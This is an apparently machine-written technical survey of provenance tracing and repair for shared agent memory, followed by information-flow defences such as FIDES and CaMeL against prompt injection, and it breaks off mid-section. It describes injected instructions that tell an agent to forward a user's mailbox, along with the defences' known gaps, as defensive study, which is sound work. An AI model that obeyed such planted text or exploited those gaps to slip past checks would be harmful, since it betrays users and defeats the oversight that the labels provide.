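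In OpenLineage, a producer can add detail to a job, run or dataset by attaching facets, which are separate pieces of metadata, each with its own schema. There are facets for the text of an SQL query, the source code version, the parent run and the dataset version.

OpenLineage suits files and other artifacts. If agent C's report is a file in cloud storage, OpenLineage can link it to the run that wrote it, and link that run to its input files and script version. Someone who finds a bad input file then knows which jobs to run again. Overwritten files are harder to trace, because a dataset's name comes from its physical location and stays the same when the content changes. The version facet distinguishes old content from new, but only if the storage system keeps versions. Otherwise the auditor has to compare when the runs took place.

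For a shared memory, the result depends heavily on what the team treats as a dataset. The table below applies if the software reports agent C's writes the same way as agent B's.

| How the team stores and reports its entries | Links in the graph | Forward trace from E1 |
|---|---|---|
| the whole memory as one table | memory → memory | the whole memory |
| prices and budgets in two tables, with links between columns | price column → budget column | every budget, for any part |
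| one file per entry, with lists of inputs and outputs only | E1 and E2 → both E3 and E4 | E3, E4, E5, E6 |
| one file per entry, with exact links | E1 and E2 → E3; E2 → E4 | E3, E5, E6 |

Column-level lineage can show that budgets come from prices and volumes, but not which price went into which budget. ProvSQL instead annotates individual rows.

Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes how the Presto query engine reports links between columns through OpenLineage. Each link is direct or indirect, with a subtype for its role in the SQL. In an OpenLineage example, a column copied unchanged has a direct link to its source, and the columns that determine the sort order have indirect links. If one column plays several roles, Presto reports it once and lists all its roles. OpenLineage warns that indirect links can connect almost every output column to every input column, which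 it calls very inefficient.

### From all possible links to exact ones

The third row of the table above falsely marks the schedule because OpenLineage's original rule treats every input of a run as feeding every output. With n inputs and m outputs, the rule produces n × m links. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that copies table A to table C and table B to table D. A reader of the event may infer four links, two of which are false. According to the paper, whose authors include several OpenLineage maintainers, the rule works for most jobs because they write only one output. It works much less well for an agent that reads many inputs and then writes several entries.

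They proposed two new facets that name the sources of each output. The facets entered the specification with OpenLineage's *1.53.0* (2026), a release of 1 September. Agent B's two entries would look like this:

```
"lineage": { "entries": [
  { "namespace": "team-store", "name": "E3", "type": "DATASET",
    "inputs": [
      { "namespace": "team-store", "name": "E1", "type": "DATASET" },
      { "namespace": "team-store", "name": "E2", "type": "DATASET" } ] },
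  { "namespace": "team-store", "name": "E4", "type": "DATASET",
    "inputs": [
      { "namespace": "team-store", "name": "E2", "type": "DATASET" } ] }
] }
```

According to OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, software that reads such an event should not add the all-to-all links. The facet can also link two jobs directly when no dataset lies between them, so it can represent a message from one agent to another, much as `wasInformedBy` does. The other new facet attaches lineage to a dataset, such as a database view, without any job.

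The new format can record the correct dependency, but the producer still has to know that the schedule depended only on the volume. Obuchowski and colleagues describe client software that can generate the new facets from old events. If an old event lists only inputs and outputs, the facet generated from it can be no more precise, but readers may still take its presence as proof that somebody knew the exact links.

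Recording lineage correctly is difficult even for SQL. The release notes for OpenLineage 1.53.0 include seven fixes for inputs that the SQL parser had missed, such as tables read only inside a HAVING clause or a join condition. When the parser misses an input, the record can fail to show which data was derived from it. The release also fixes the opposite error, in which the integration for Spark, a data-processing engine, reported some read-only operations as writes.

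The same notes cover integrations with data tools such as Spark, Flink and dbt, but none with an agent framework. According to the abstract of *Five years of OpenLineage*, an AI Council conference talk, agents need the standard because they increasingly decide where to read data from and what to trust. An agent making those decisions consults the lineage of existing data, which is a different task from recording what it writes to shared memory.

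### PROV-AGENT: prompts and model calls in the same graph

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) points out that agent frameworks may log prompts and replies but usually keep them apart from the rest of the workflow. A scientist can therefore read a model's answer but can't see which later results relied on it. The paper, from Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories, adds classes to PROV so that model calls and ordinary computing tasks appear in one graph.

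| PROV-AGENT class | Type in PROV | In agent B's work |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | agent | agent B |
| AgentTool | activity | the tool call that writes the schedule |
| AIModelInvocation | activity | one call to the language model |
| Prompt | entity | the text that the tool sends to the model |
| ResponseData | entity | the model's reply |
| DomainData | entity | E1, E2 and E4 |

A model call uses a prompt and generates a reply, and a `wasInformedBy` link connects the tool call to the model call. The record also includes the model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Other classes describe where a task ran and how much computing power it used.

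The capture works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and their tools. Since MCP tools have well-defined arguments and return values, software can record both. The authors extended Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, in two places:

1. The programmer puts a decorator, a one-line instruction, above each tool's function. Whenever the tool runs, Flowcept records its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent.
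2. The programmer wraps the object that calls the language model. The wrapper records each prompt and reply together with the model's details.

Flowcept sends these records to a central service, which stores them in one database. The wrapper works with the model interfaces of LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI, but a developer still has to add it and the decorator to the code.

This design affects which data can be traced in a shared memory. The queries that Souza and colleagues describe trace a decision back to earlier data through the inputs of the tool call. If agent B passes E1 and E2 to the tool as arguments, the graph links both to the schedule. If the tool instead fetches E1 inside its own code and pastes it into the prompt, the record will contain the text "12 euros", but the decorator will not record E1 as an argument. Flowcept can also collect data from some databases and file systems,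 which might record the missing link if someone has set it up for that memory.

### A 3D printer as the test case

The evaluation uses a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer simulates the effects of different settings for the next layer. An analysis routine scores the options. An agent then asks GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose among them, and its choice becomes an input to the next decision. One bad choice can therefore affect the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers.

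The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that mimics the planned one, again across edge devices, cloud services and high-performance computers. They present five queries:

- What is the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, what were the scores, and what reasoning did the model give?
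- Which prompt and reply led to a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later activities?
- Where did erroneous data originate, and how did it spread?

The first three questions are backward traces that differ in how much they return. The fourth is a forward trace, and the last goes in both directions. A user can ask these questions in ordinary language through a chat window.

For the fourth query, the search repeatedly follows `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` from one decision to the next. Because every decision takes the previous one as an input, a search from a faulty choice at layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print returns all 998 later decisions. This may be sensible for a print, since the later layers lie on top of the faulty one. But the result only shows which decisions have a path back to the error. Under W3C's definition, that is not enough to conclude that they all derive from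 it, since the agent might have made the same choice at layer 500 anyway.

Souza and colleagues report no figures for running-time overhead, storage overhead or accuracy. They did not plant errors and count how many of the affected outputs a trace found, or how many outputs it wrongly marked as affected. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, shows that the graph can answer these kinds of questions. The overhead and the completeness of the answers in a large workflow remain unknown.

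### Recovering links from a log of tool calls

Many agent runs have no lineage record, only a list of tool calls in the order they happened. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the VLDB database conference, describes a prototype that tries to reconstruct the lineage afterward. The prototype treats each tool call as an activity and extracts entities from its response, such as filenames, web addresses and storage identifiers. It then searches for links in three stages.

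The first stage looks for exact references. Write K(eⱼ) for the identifying strings of an entity from call j, and refs(cᵢ) for the references in the arguments of call i. The prototype adds a link from eⱼ to call i if

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

A later call mentions something that an earlier call produced. The second stage collects weaker evidence, such as a value, column name or search term that appears in both an earlier response and a later call's arguments. In the third stage, a language model receives the draft graph and these candidate matches, then proposes changes. The software accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, is consistent with the order of events and fits the graph's format. Each link has a label for its kind of evidence, so a reviewer can set the model's suggestions aside.

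In the price example, the first stage would find the link from the budget to the purchase order if agent C passed the identifier E3 as an argument. If the agent passed only the amount, the second stage could match the figure 12,000 in both entries. The link from the price to the budget is harder to find because agent B multiplied 12 by 1,000, and the call that wrote the result may contain neither the identifier E1 nor the figure 12. A language model might detect that the numbers fit. Matching can also produce false candidates, such as a link between the price and the schedule because both name the same part. An influence that leaves no common string requires other methods, such as the semantic estimates of NeuroTaint, which a later section covers.

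Teams can make the first stage more useful by requiring agents to pass identifiers instead of copied values. This takes little effort, but it only helps with links that the agent knows about and declares.

The published evidence for the reconstruction is thin. Wu and colleagues hand-labeled 234 correct links in ten logs and call their preliminary results promising, but they do not report how many of these links the prototype found or how many false links it added. They say a full evaluation is under way.

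The paper also describes two demonstrations. In the first, an agent makes many tool calls to work on a physics problem, and the graph shows several constants feeding one calculation, whose result feeds two others. The agent's calls covered the steps that the benchmark expected, but this checks the agent's work, not the links in the graph. The second demonstration compares three runs of a gene-analysis task. The prototype groups similar tool calls across the runs and merges them into one graph, in which the highest-scoring run follows a direct path and the others make detours. This can help a developer remove unnecessary calls, although a link that recurs in several runs may be the same reconstruction error repeated.

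Wu and colleagues name very long logs, large collections of logs, and the lack of benchmarks with known correct links as open problems. Until such benchmarks exist, an auditor who has only a log could follow the exact references first and then check the remaining candidate entries by hand.

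## Tracing and undoing damage in computer systems: TaintDroid, BackTracker and Retro

Operating systems don't normally record what each piece of data was derived from, and most programs never declare what they used. An administrator who discovers a break-in or a wrong setting still has to find out which files and programs it affected. Researchers have traced such damage at the level of individual instructions inside a program and at the level of the reads and writes that programs request from the operating system. Some later systems also repair the damage.

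### TaintDroid: labels that follow each instruction

Dynamic taint tracking applies labels to data inside a running program. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert et al., 2010) used it to find out what 30 popular Android apps did with private data such as the phone's location. Data receives a label at a source, such as the location service, and propagation rules determine how each instruction passes the label on. At a sink, here the network connection, the software checks which labels the outgoing data carries.

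Android apps of that time ran in an interpreter, a program that executes simple instructions. Enck and colleagues added a labelling rule for each kind of instruction. In the main rules below, L(x) is the set of labels on x.

| Instruction | Rule |
|---|---|
| a ← constant | L(a) = ∅ |
| a ← b | L(a) = L(b) |
| a ← b + c, or other arithmetic | L(a) = L(b) ∪ L(c) |
| array[i] ← a | L(array) = L(array) ∪ L(a) |
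| a ← array[i] | L(a) = L(array) ∪ L(i) |

If agent B were an ordinary program, these rules would handle most of the price example correctly:

```
price   = read(E1)        labels: E1
units   = read(E2)        labels: E2
budget  = price * units   labels: E1, E2
days    = units / 100     labels: E2
approve = 0               labels: none
if price < 15:
    approve = 1           labels: none
```

The budget has the price's label and the delivery time does not, so no descendant is missed and nothing is over-marked until the last line. There, the wrong price of 12 euros causes the approval, but `approve` gets no label because the instruction that sets it only copies the constant 1. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects a result by deciding which instructions run.

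Labelling everything inside the `if` block would not be enough. At the correct price of 21 euros, the block never runs and `approve` stays 0. That value also depends on the price, but the tracker's rules apply only to instructions that run, so it would have to analyze the branch that the program did not take. Enck and colleagues left out implicit flows because tracking them requires this kind of code analysis, slows the program and labels too much data. They acknowledge that a malicious app can use this gap to leak data.

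Labels on containers cause the opposite error: they mark too much data. TaintDroid stores one label set for each array, file and message between apps, so one labelled item marks everything stored with it. The IMSI, a SIM card's subscriber number, begins with country and network codes that Android uses as settings in many messages. Its label spread so widely that it became unmanageable, and the team stopped labelling it. A shared memory with one label per file of notes could have the same problem.

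Some library code runs outside the interpreter, where TaintDroid cannot track individual instructions. If such a function handles only numbers and text, TaintDroid gives its result the labels of all its arguments. A language model is a similar black box, and a later section describes how the agent planners FIDES and CaMeL use labels around it.

In the app study, TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections. Enck and colleagues checked them by hand and found no false alarms, though they couldn't rule out leaks that TaintDroid had missed. Fifteen apps were sending the user's location to advertising servers. The measured costs were modest:

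| Test on a Nexus One phone | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Processor-heavy benchmark | 14% more time |
| Messages between apps | 27% more time |
| Taking a picture | 29% more time |
| Memory during the benchmark | 4.4% more |

The abstract of the 2014 journal version of *TaintDroid* gives a higher figure, 32%, for the processor-heavy benchmark. Memory use is low partly because each variable has room for only 32 different labels. That is enough for categories such as "location" or "microphone", but a store with a separate label for each of 10,000 entries would need a different format.

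### BackTracker: walking back through system events

Researchers at the University of Michigan built BackTracker in 2003 to help administrators who had found signs of a break-in, such as a modified file, work out how the intruder got in. It logs interactions among processes (running programs) and files, but not what happens inside a process. A process that reads a file depends on that file from then on, a file depends on any process that writes to it, and a new process depends on the one that started it.

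The search reads the log from the latest event to the earliest. It begins with the suspicious object and adds whatever affected an object already in the graph, provided that the event happened early enough to matter. If the agents in the price example were processes and the entries were files, the log might contain these events:

1. Agent A writes E1.
2. Agent B reads E1 and E2.
3. Agent B writes E3.
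4. Agent B writes E4.
5. Agent C reads E3.
6. Agent C writes E6.
7. Agent C reads E4.
8. Agent C writes E5.

The search starts from the purchase order, E6, and skips events 8 and 7 because they happened too late to affect the order. Event 6 adds agent C, event 5 adds the budget, and event 3 adds agent B. The search then reaches E1, E2 and agent A, and correctly leaves out the schedule and the report.

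The Michigan team tested BackTracker on three real attacks against a machine they had set up as bait and on one attack they carried out themselves. The table uses the team's names for the attacks.

| Attack | Events in the log | Events in the graph | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| bind | 1,204,166 | 9,825 | 28 |
| ptrace | same log as bind | 2,635 | 25 |
| openssl-too | 382,955 | 2,414 | 41 |
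| the team's own | 55,894,869 | 3,387 | 81 |

BackTracker relies heavily on filters to narrow down what it shows. One hides files that nobody changed during the logged period, and hiding them cannot break a chain of events within that period. Another ignores a few files that almost every session reads and writes, such as the command history, and could remove a link that matters. A shared memory could have similar entries, such as a status note that every agent reads and updates. Logging slowed a very busy machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of compressed data a day.

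Some links never appear in the log. If an intruder steals a password and logs in with it a week later, the search stops at that login, because only the intruder's memory connects it to the theft. The example in the first section has the same kind of gap, because agent B sent the budget to agent C in a direct message.

Forward tracing was harder. If an intruder changes the password file, a forward tracer marks every later login as affected, because each login reads that file, and then marks every file those users modify. The Michigan team expected nearly everything on the machine to be marked soon. They had also built a forward tracer, but wrote that removing its false dependencies needed significant further research.

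### Dependency explosion, and how BEEP reduces it

Even a backward trace can return far too much when a program runs for a long time. Suppose a browser reads from 200 websites before it saves a file. The log records one process with 200 inputs and one output, but not which input affected the output. As *ProTracer* (2016) explains, the usual analysis assumes that every input influences all later outputs, so it traces the file back to all 200 websites. Security researchers call this dependency explosion.

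BEEP, a system from 2013, divides each process into smaller units. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, noticed that long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or a network request, and then handles it. They found this structure in all 94 applications they examined. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit, so an output depends only on the inputs of its own unit unless there is evidence of a link to another unit.

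Finding those links is the difficult part. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts requests and puts them in a queue, and another thread takes them out and answers them. The two units that handle the same request should be linked. But every worker unit also updates a shared log buffer, and counting that as a link would join them all again. BEEP distinguishes these cases in training runs by looking for instructions that access a different piece of memory for each request and ignoring those that access the same piece every time. It can therefore miss a link in real use if that link never occurred in training, although Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely.

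In their main example, a user keeps a mail program and a browser open, views 14 emails and visits 11 websites in 29 minutes. One email links to a malicious program, which the user downloads and runs. The team traced that program back with several methods, including one that starts a new segment whenever a process reads from the network.

| Method | Processes | Files | Connections | Edges | Finds the harmful email? |
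|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 | only as one of many |
| New segment at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 | no |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 | yes |

The network-based method removes more than half of the edges but also cuts the path to the harmful email, so a smaller graph is not necessarily better. Across three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller than those from the ordinary log. BEEP added less than 1.4% to running time and an average of 12.28% to log space. *MPI*, a later system, avoids training by having developers mark the tasks in the source code, and reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead than BEEP or *ProTracer*.

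### A long context has the same problem

An agent that works in one long session resembles the browser, because whatever it reads stays in its context (the text the model receives with each call) and could affect any later output. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks in a session, reading five new entries and writing one for each task. If nothing leaves the context, the store has to record 5 links for the first output, 10 for the second and 100 for the last, or 1,050 in total. Starting each task with a fresh context would reduce the total to 100.

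Dividing the log into tasks is not enough to get the smaller number. When a browser handles a new request, data from the previous one usually doesn't affect it unless the program passes that data on through memory. A language model, however, receives the old text again with each call. If agent B writes the schedule while the price is still in its context, the price could affect the schedule, so the log can't justify treating the schedule as a separate unit. The agent's software has to clear the context first, or have a new agent that sees only E2 write the schedule.

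Agents often carry a summary from one context to the next, and this summary plays the same role as Apache's queue. If agent B clears its context but keeps a note that "the part costs 12 euros", the price can still influence the schedule. The store therefore has to save the summary as an entry with its own parents, or the trace will stop where the first context ends.

### Retro: roll back, then run again

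Once an administrator knows what an intruder touched, the simplest repair is to restore a backup from before the attack, but that also deletes everything legitimate users have done since. Reversing only the affected changes still loses legitimate work when someone has added it to a damaged file.

Retro (2010) keeps the legitimate work by repeating it. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe a record called an action history graph, which links the actions on a machine to the data they used and changed. The repair then proceeds as follows:

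1. The administrator identifies the unwanted action.
2. Retro restores the objects that this action changed to their earlier state.
3. It finds the legitimate actions that used those objects and runs them again if their inputs are now different.
4. If a repeated action produces a different output, Retro does the same for the actions that used that output. If the output matches the old one, the repair stops along that path.

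The fourth step and the level of detail in the graph both limit how far the repair spreads. Retro can describe the same objects and actions at several levels of abstraction, which is called refinement. If an intruder changes the password file, a graph that tracks whole files makes every later login depend on that change. A graph that tracks individual accounts would show that most logins read a line the intruder never touched, so Retro would not need to repeat them.

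The method also applies to problems other than attacks. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, Kim's (2014) dissertation on Retro, mentions administrators who set the wrong permissions by mistake. Kim writes that recovery can take days or weeks of effort, with no guarantee that every trace of the attack is gone. Retro aims to repair the machine with minimal help from the user, but it has to keep enough history to restore old states and repeat old actions, which is more than a graph alone requires.

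*Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) extends the method to attacks that spread between machines. DARE has to track dependencies across the network, repair connections and handle daemons, which are long-running background programs. It is an early prototype with preliminary results. A team of agents on several servers would raise the same difficulties, and a long-running agent is hard to rerun from a midpoint unless its software saved its context there.

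### Repairing the wrong price

Suppose the store recorded everything in view as a parent, so E4 has the false link to E1. Suppose also, for now, that each agent always gives the same output for the same input. The repair starts by changing 12 euros to 21 euros in E1.

| Step | Changed input | New output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B writes E3 | E1 | budget of 21,000 euros | E5 and E6 need new runs |
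| Agent B writes E4 | E1 | same schedule as before | the repair stops here |
| Agent C writes E5 | E3 | report with the new budget | no later entries |
| Agent C writes E6 | E3 | order for 21,000 euros | no later entries |

E4 does not change. The false link causes one unnecessary run of agent B, whose matching output clears the schedule without anyone having to check it. Over-marking therefore adds work to the repair but does not damage the result.

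The rule can also stop at an entry that did use the price. If agent B had written only "the budget is below 25,000 euros", the sentence would be true at either price, so E3 would stay the same and would give no reason to repeat the report or the purchase order. A trace that only follows links would still mark all three.

Rerunning steps does not make up for a missing link. Without the one from E3 to E6, the purchase order stays at 12,000 euros.

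### When a rerun does not repeat itself

A language model may phrase the schedule differently the second time. Under a strict comparison, E4 would then count as changed, and the repair would rerun every step that used it, even though the delivery date is the same. Suppose that 20 entries did not depend on the price, and each has a 90% chance of being regenerated word for word. If these chances are independent, all 20 will match with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so most such repairs would include at least one harmless rewording that triggers further reruns. The more often this happens, the closer the repair comes to redoing everything the forward trace would have marked.

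The check on inputs is more reliable. If a step's entire prompt is unchanged, the software can keep the old output without calling the model, since a new output would have no better basis. If the prompt did change, the software could compare selected facts in the old and new outputs instead of the whole texts. For example, the schedule would pass if its delivery date and quantity stayed the same. Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the comparison would miss any other change, such as a different carrier recommended because of the price.

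Even a changed date doesn't prove the price mattered, because the model might have chosen another date anyway. A few extra runs with the old price of 12 euros would show how much the date varies by itself, but they would require more model calls. A later section covers tests of this kind.

Rerunning a tool can also bring in new information. If agent A reads the supplier's page again during the repair, it may find that the price has risen to 22 euros. The new price is useful for a new order, but using it in the repair mixes the correction of an old mistake with an update. To correct only the mistake, the software has to give agent A the saved copy of the page, which shows 21 euros.

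Actions outside the store are even harder to undo. Rolling back E6 deletes the record of the purchase order but does not recall the order from the supplier. If the repair then repeats agent C's step without special handling, the supplier receives a second order for 21,000 euros. The repair software should therefore run such steps without sending anything, and propose an amendment or a cancellation for a person to approve. If the new order is identical to the old one, the software should send nothing, because the supplier already has the first order.

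The supplier may also have replied in the meantime. Suppose it wrote, "We cannot deliver 1,000 units for 12,000 euros", and an agent saved the message as a new entry. The log contains no reply to the corrected order, so the software can't replay that part of the exchange. It also shouldn't delete the message, since the supplier did send it, and whoever amends the order needs to know that the first one was refused.

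## Trust labels within an agent's run: FIDES and CaMeL

Software can't recall an order once the supplier has it, so it helps to stop a doubtful order before it goes out. Information-flow control does this by passing labels from inputs to results, as in TaintDroid, and checking them before the agent acts.

FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, applied the method to language-model agents in 2025. Both are designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's mailbox.

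### Denning's lattice

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, meaning that they are ordered by how restrictive they are and any two have a join. The order is written ⊑, which *ACE* (2025), a security design for apps built on language models, reads as "may flow into". The join L₁ ⊔ L₂ is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels.

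Suppose the purchasing manager entered the order volume (E2), and agent A's price note (E1) came from the supplier's public web page. The budget (E3) combines the two. Its label depends on which lattice the system uses:

| Lattice | Label on E1 | Label on E2 | Label on E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: trusted (T) ⊑ untrusted (U) | U | T | U |
| Confidentiality: public ⊑ secret | public | secret | secret |
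| Possible writers; the join is the union | supplier, agent A | manager | supplier, agent A, manager |
| Permitted readers; the join is the intersection | purchasing, finance | purchasing, production | purchasing |

The integrity label is the relevant one when an entry is wrong. A label of T or U carries much less information than lineage, because it shows whether an untrusted source contributed but not which one. If each entry had its own label and labels were joined by union, an output's label would list every entry that might have influenced it.

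An integrity label also doesn't indicate whether the content is correct. E1 is untrusted because it came from a public web page. If agent A had misread a trusted price list in the same way, E1 would be labeled trusted, and the wrong price would pass the checks below.

### FIDES: one label for the whole context

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, begin with a basic planner, the part of an agent that decides when to query the model or call a tool. They add labels to it as follows:

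1. The user's request starts the conversation with the label T.
2. When a tool returns data, the planner adds the data to the conversation and joins its label to that of the whole conversation.
3. The model receives the whole conversation, so its reply gets the conversation's label.
4. If the reply asks for a tool call, the call and its arguments inherit the reply's label.
5. A policy check allows or refuses the call before it runs.

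In the price example, agent B's context is still trusted after the agent reads the order volume. Once the agent reads the price, its context becomes untrusted and stays that way, so both the budget (E3) and the delivery schedule (E4) get the label U, even though the schedule didn't depend on the price. The same over-marking occurs in a trace that counts everything in view as a parent. If agent B had written the schedule before reading the price, the schedule would have stayed trusted.

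Costa and colleagues give two main policies. The integrity policy lets an agent make a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets an agent send data only to people allowed to read it. If agent C reads the budget and then tries to place the purchase order, the integrity policy blocks the order. It would also block a correct order for 21,000 euros, since that price would come from the same web page.

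### Keeping untrusted data in variables

The full FIDES planner avoids much of this over-marking by keeping untrusted data away from the planning model. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation's label doesn't change. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, and FIDES inserts the real value and its label just before the call.

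Agent B would then see "1,000 units" but a name such as `#price` in place of the price. It could ask a calculator tool to multiply `#price` by 1,000 and save the result as E3, which would get the label U. It could write the schedule, E4, from the volume alone, and E4 would get the label T. These labels match the true dependencies in the example. No one has to estimate what influenced the model, because the model never saw the price.

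The purchase order is a harder case. The manager asked agent C to place it, so the decision to call the ordering tool is trusted, but the amount comes from an untrusted variable. A policy that requires trusted arguments would stop the order, while one that checks only the decision would let it go out with the wrong amount. Costa and colleagues discuss both options, but the policies in their tests did not require trusted arguments.

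Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without knowing what a variable contains. FIDES offers two tools for this:

- **`inspect`** shows the variable to the planner, and the conversation then takes on its label.
- **`query_llm`** sends the variable to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

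FIDES can include an answer's form in its label. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, because a single bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. But a wrong price can still do damage through a yes-or-no answer. If agent B asks whether the part costs less than 15 euros, agent A's mistake changes the answer from no to yes, and the order could go ahead.

### How FIDES performed in AgentDojo

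AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks planted to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues ran each planner five times with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of attacks that succeeded.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
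| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

With checks on, FIDES completes about 50% of tasks on average across settings, against 42% for the basic planner. The lead grows to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that handles variables better. FIDES does worse in the travel setting, where the policies already allow many actions in an untrusted context and the variables only make the task harder for GPT-4o. In banking, many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are supposed to block.

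The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of security than they look, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This made the labels correct for these attacks by design. In a real deployment, someone would have to assign labels without knowing where an attack will come from. Costa and colleagues also left out attacks that changed the text of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. A wrong price copied unnoticed into a report does the same kind of harm, so the tests provide little evidence about it.

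The FIDES paper reports no token counts or running times. Each call to `query_llm` adds a turn, which takes extra time and tokens, and FIDES had not yet been optimized for efficiency.

### CaMeL: write the program before reading the data

Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that, before CaMeL, he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years. Like FIDES, CaMeL builds on his earlier idea of giving untrusted text to a separate model without tools. It differs from FIDES mainly in that its planning model writes a program instead of choosing one tool call at a time.

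A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the program in a restricted version of Python. It does not see the emails or documents that the program will read. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text when the program asks for it. An interpreter runs the program and attaches metadata to each value, recording where it came from and who may use it. For agent B, the program might look like this, with the interpreter's record on the right:

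```
note   = read_entry("E1")                 source: web page
units  = read_entry("E2")                 source: manager
price  = quarantined(note, "unit price")  source: web page
budget = price * units                    source: web page, manager
write_entry("E3", budget)
days   = units / 100                      source: manager
write_entry("E4", days)
```

Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the sources of the arguments. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it. The web page would be among the sources of the purchase order's amount, so a person could find the price of 21 euros there.

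The schedule's provenance record leaves out the price's source because the line that computes the schedule doesn't use the price. As with a database query, the program shows which inputs each step used, but it can't show which parts of its input the quarantined model used. If the program sent the model both notes and requested a sensible schedule, the schedule's record would list both sources. If it sent only the volume, the price could not affect the schedule through that call.

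Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL also assumes the request is trustworthy. Teams of agents can easily break this assumption. If agent B sends agent C a message with the wrong amount, such as "order the part for 12,000 euros", and agent C's planner treats the message as its request, that amount goes straight into a program that the interpreter treats as trusted. The software would have to give such a message the label of the entries it is based on.

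Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company and propose their own extensions to CaMeL, report that it completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data the same, however risky the action. They don't say which model they used or how many attacks succeeded, which rules out a direct comparison with the FIDES results.

Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, by their estimate, and a task in which the quarantined model reviews ten emails can take more than ten seconds. They say that saving common plans and using ordinary parsers for structured data cut tokens and delay by up to half, but this figure comes from internal tests. Each tool also needs its own policy, which becomes hard to manage in a company with hundreds of tools.

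### Decisions, unlabelled tools and the systems of 2026

FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly from one place to another. It doesn't cover implicit flows, in which data affects only the agent's choice of action. Like TaintDroid's developers, they left this gap on purpose. In their view, closing it would effectively mean that once the agent had called a tool that may read secrets, it could no longer call any tool that writes public data.

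*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier design, f-secure, that keeps untrusted information out of planning. Costa and colleagues note that its implementation has the same gap and still lets untrusted data affect plans indirectly.

Two systems from 2026 do track influence through control decisions. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan before running it. Every step inside a branch also gets the label of the branch's condition, so an approval that depends on an untrusted price is itself untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger property for a small programming language with built-in model calls. This property is a form of noninterference that also covers influence through control decisions. The proof has to be about probabilities because the same prompt can produce different replies.

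*APPA* (2026) handles tools that have no labels. It keeps a list of sources whose labels are still unknown, and a registered check can later assign each one a label within a preset limit. This could help a team whose store already holds many untagged entries. Its guarantee holds only if the check never gives a source a more permissive label than it should have.

### Label creep

Joins can only make a label more restrictive, so an agent that keeps reading ends up with the most restrictive label of anything it has read, an effect called label creep. Suppose 5% of the entries in a store are untrusted and an agent reads entries at random. The probability that its context is still trusted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, after 20 entries and about 0.6% after 100.

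In AgentDojo, this problem accounts for much of the basic planner's drop in the Slack tasks, from 93.3% to 20.0%. *MemLineage* shows the same problem in small, scripted tests of 13 legitimate actions, in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted data. A check on the label of the whole context blocked all 13. A check on each argument could allow nine, in some cases by replacing an untrusted value with a trusted one.

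FIDES and CaMeL reduce label creep by keeping data apart, but it returns whenever a model reads several inputs together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem, because for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. It suggests softer labels that measure how much information came from each input.

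### Permissive propagation: answer again with less

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) propose a way to avoid label creep. They look for a smaller, more trusted part of the context that would have supported the same answer, then have the model answer again from that part alone.

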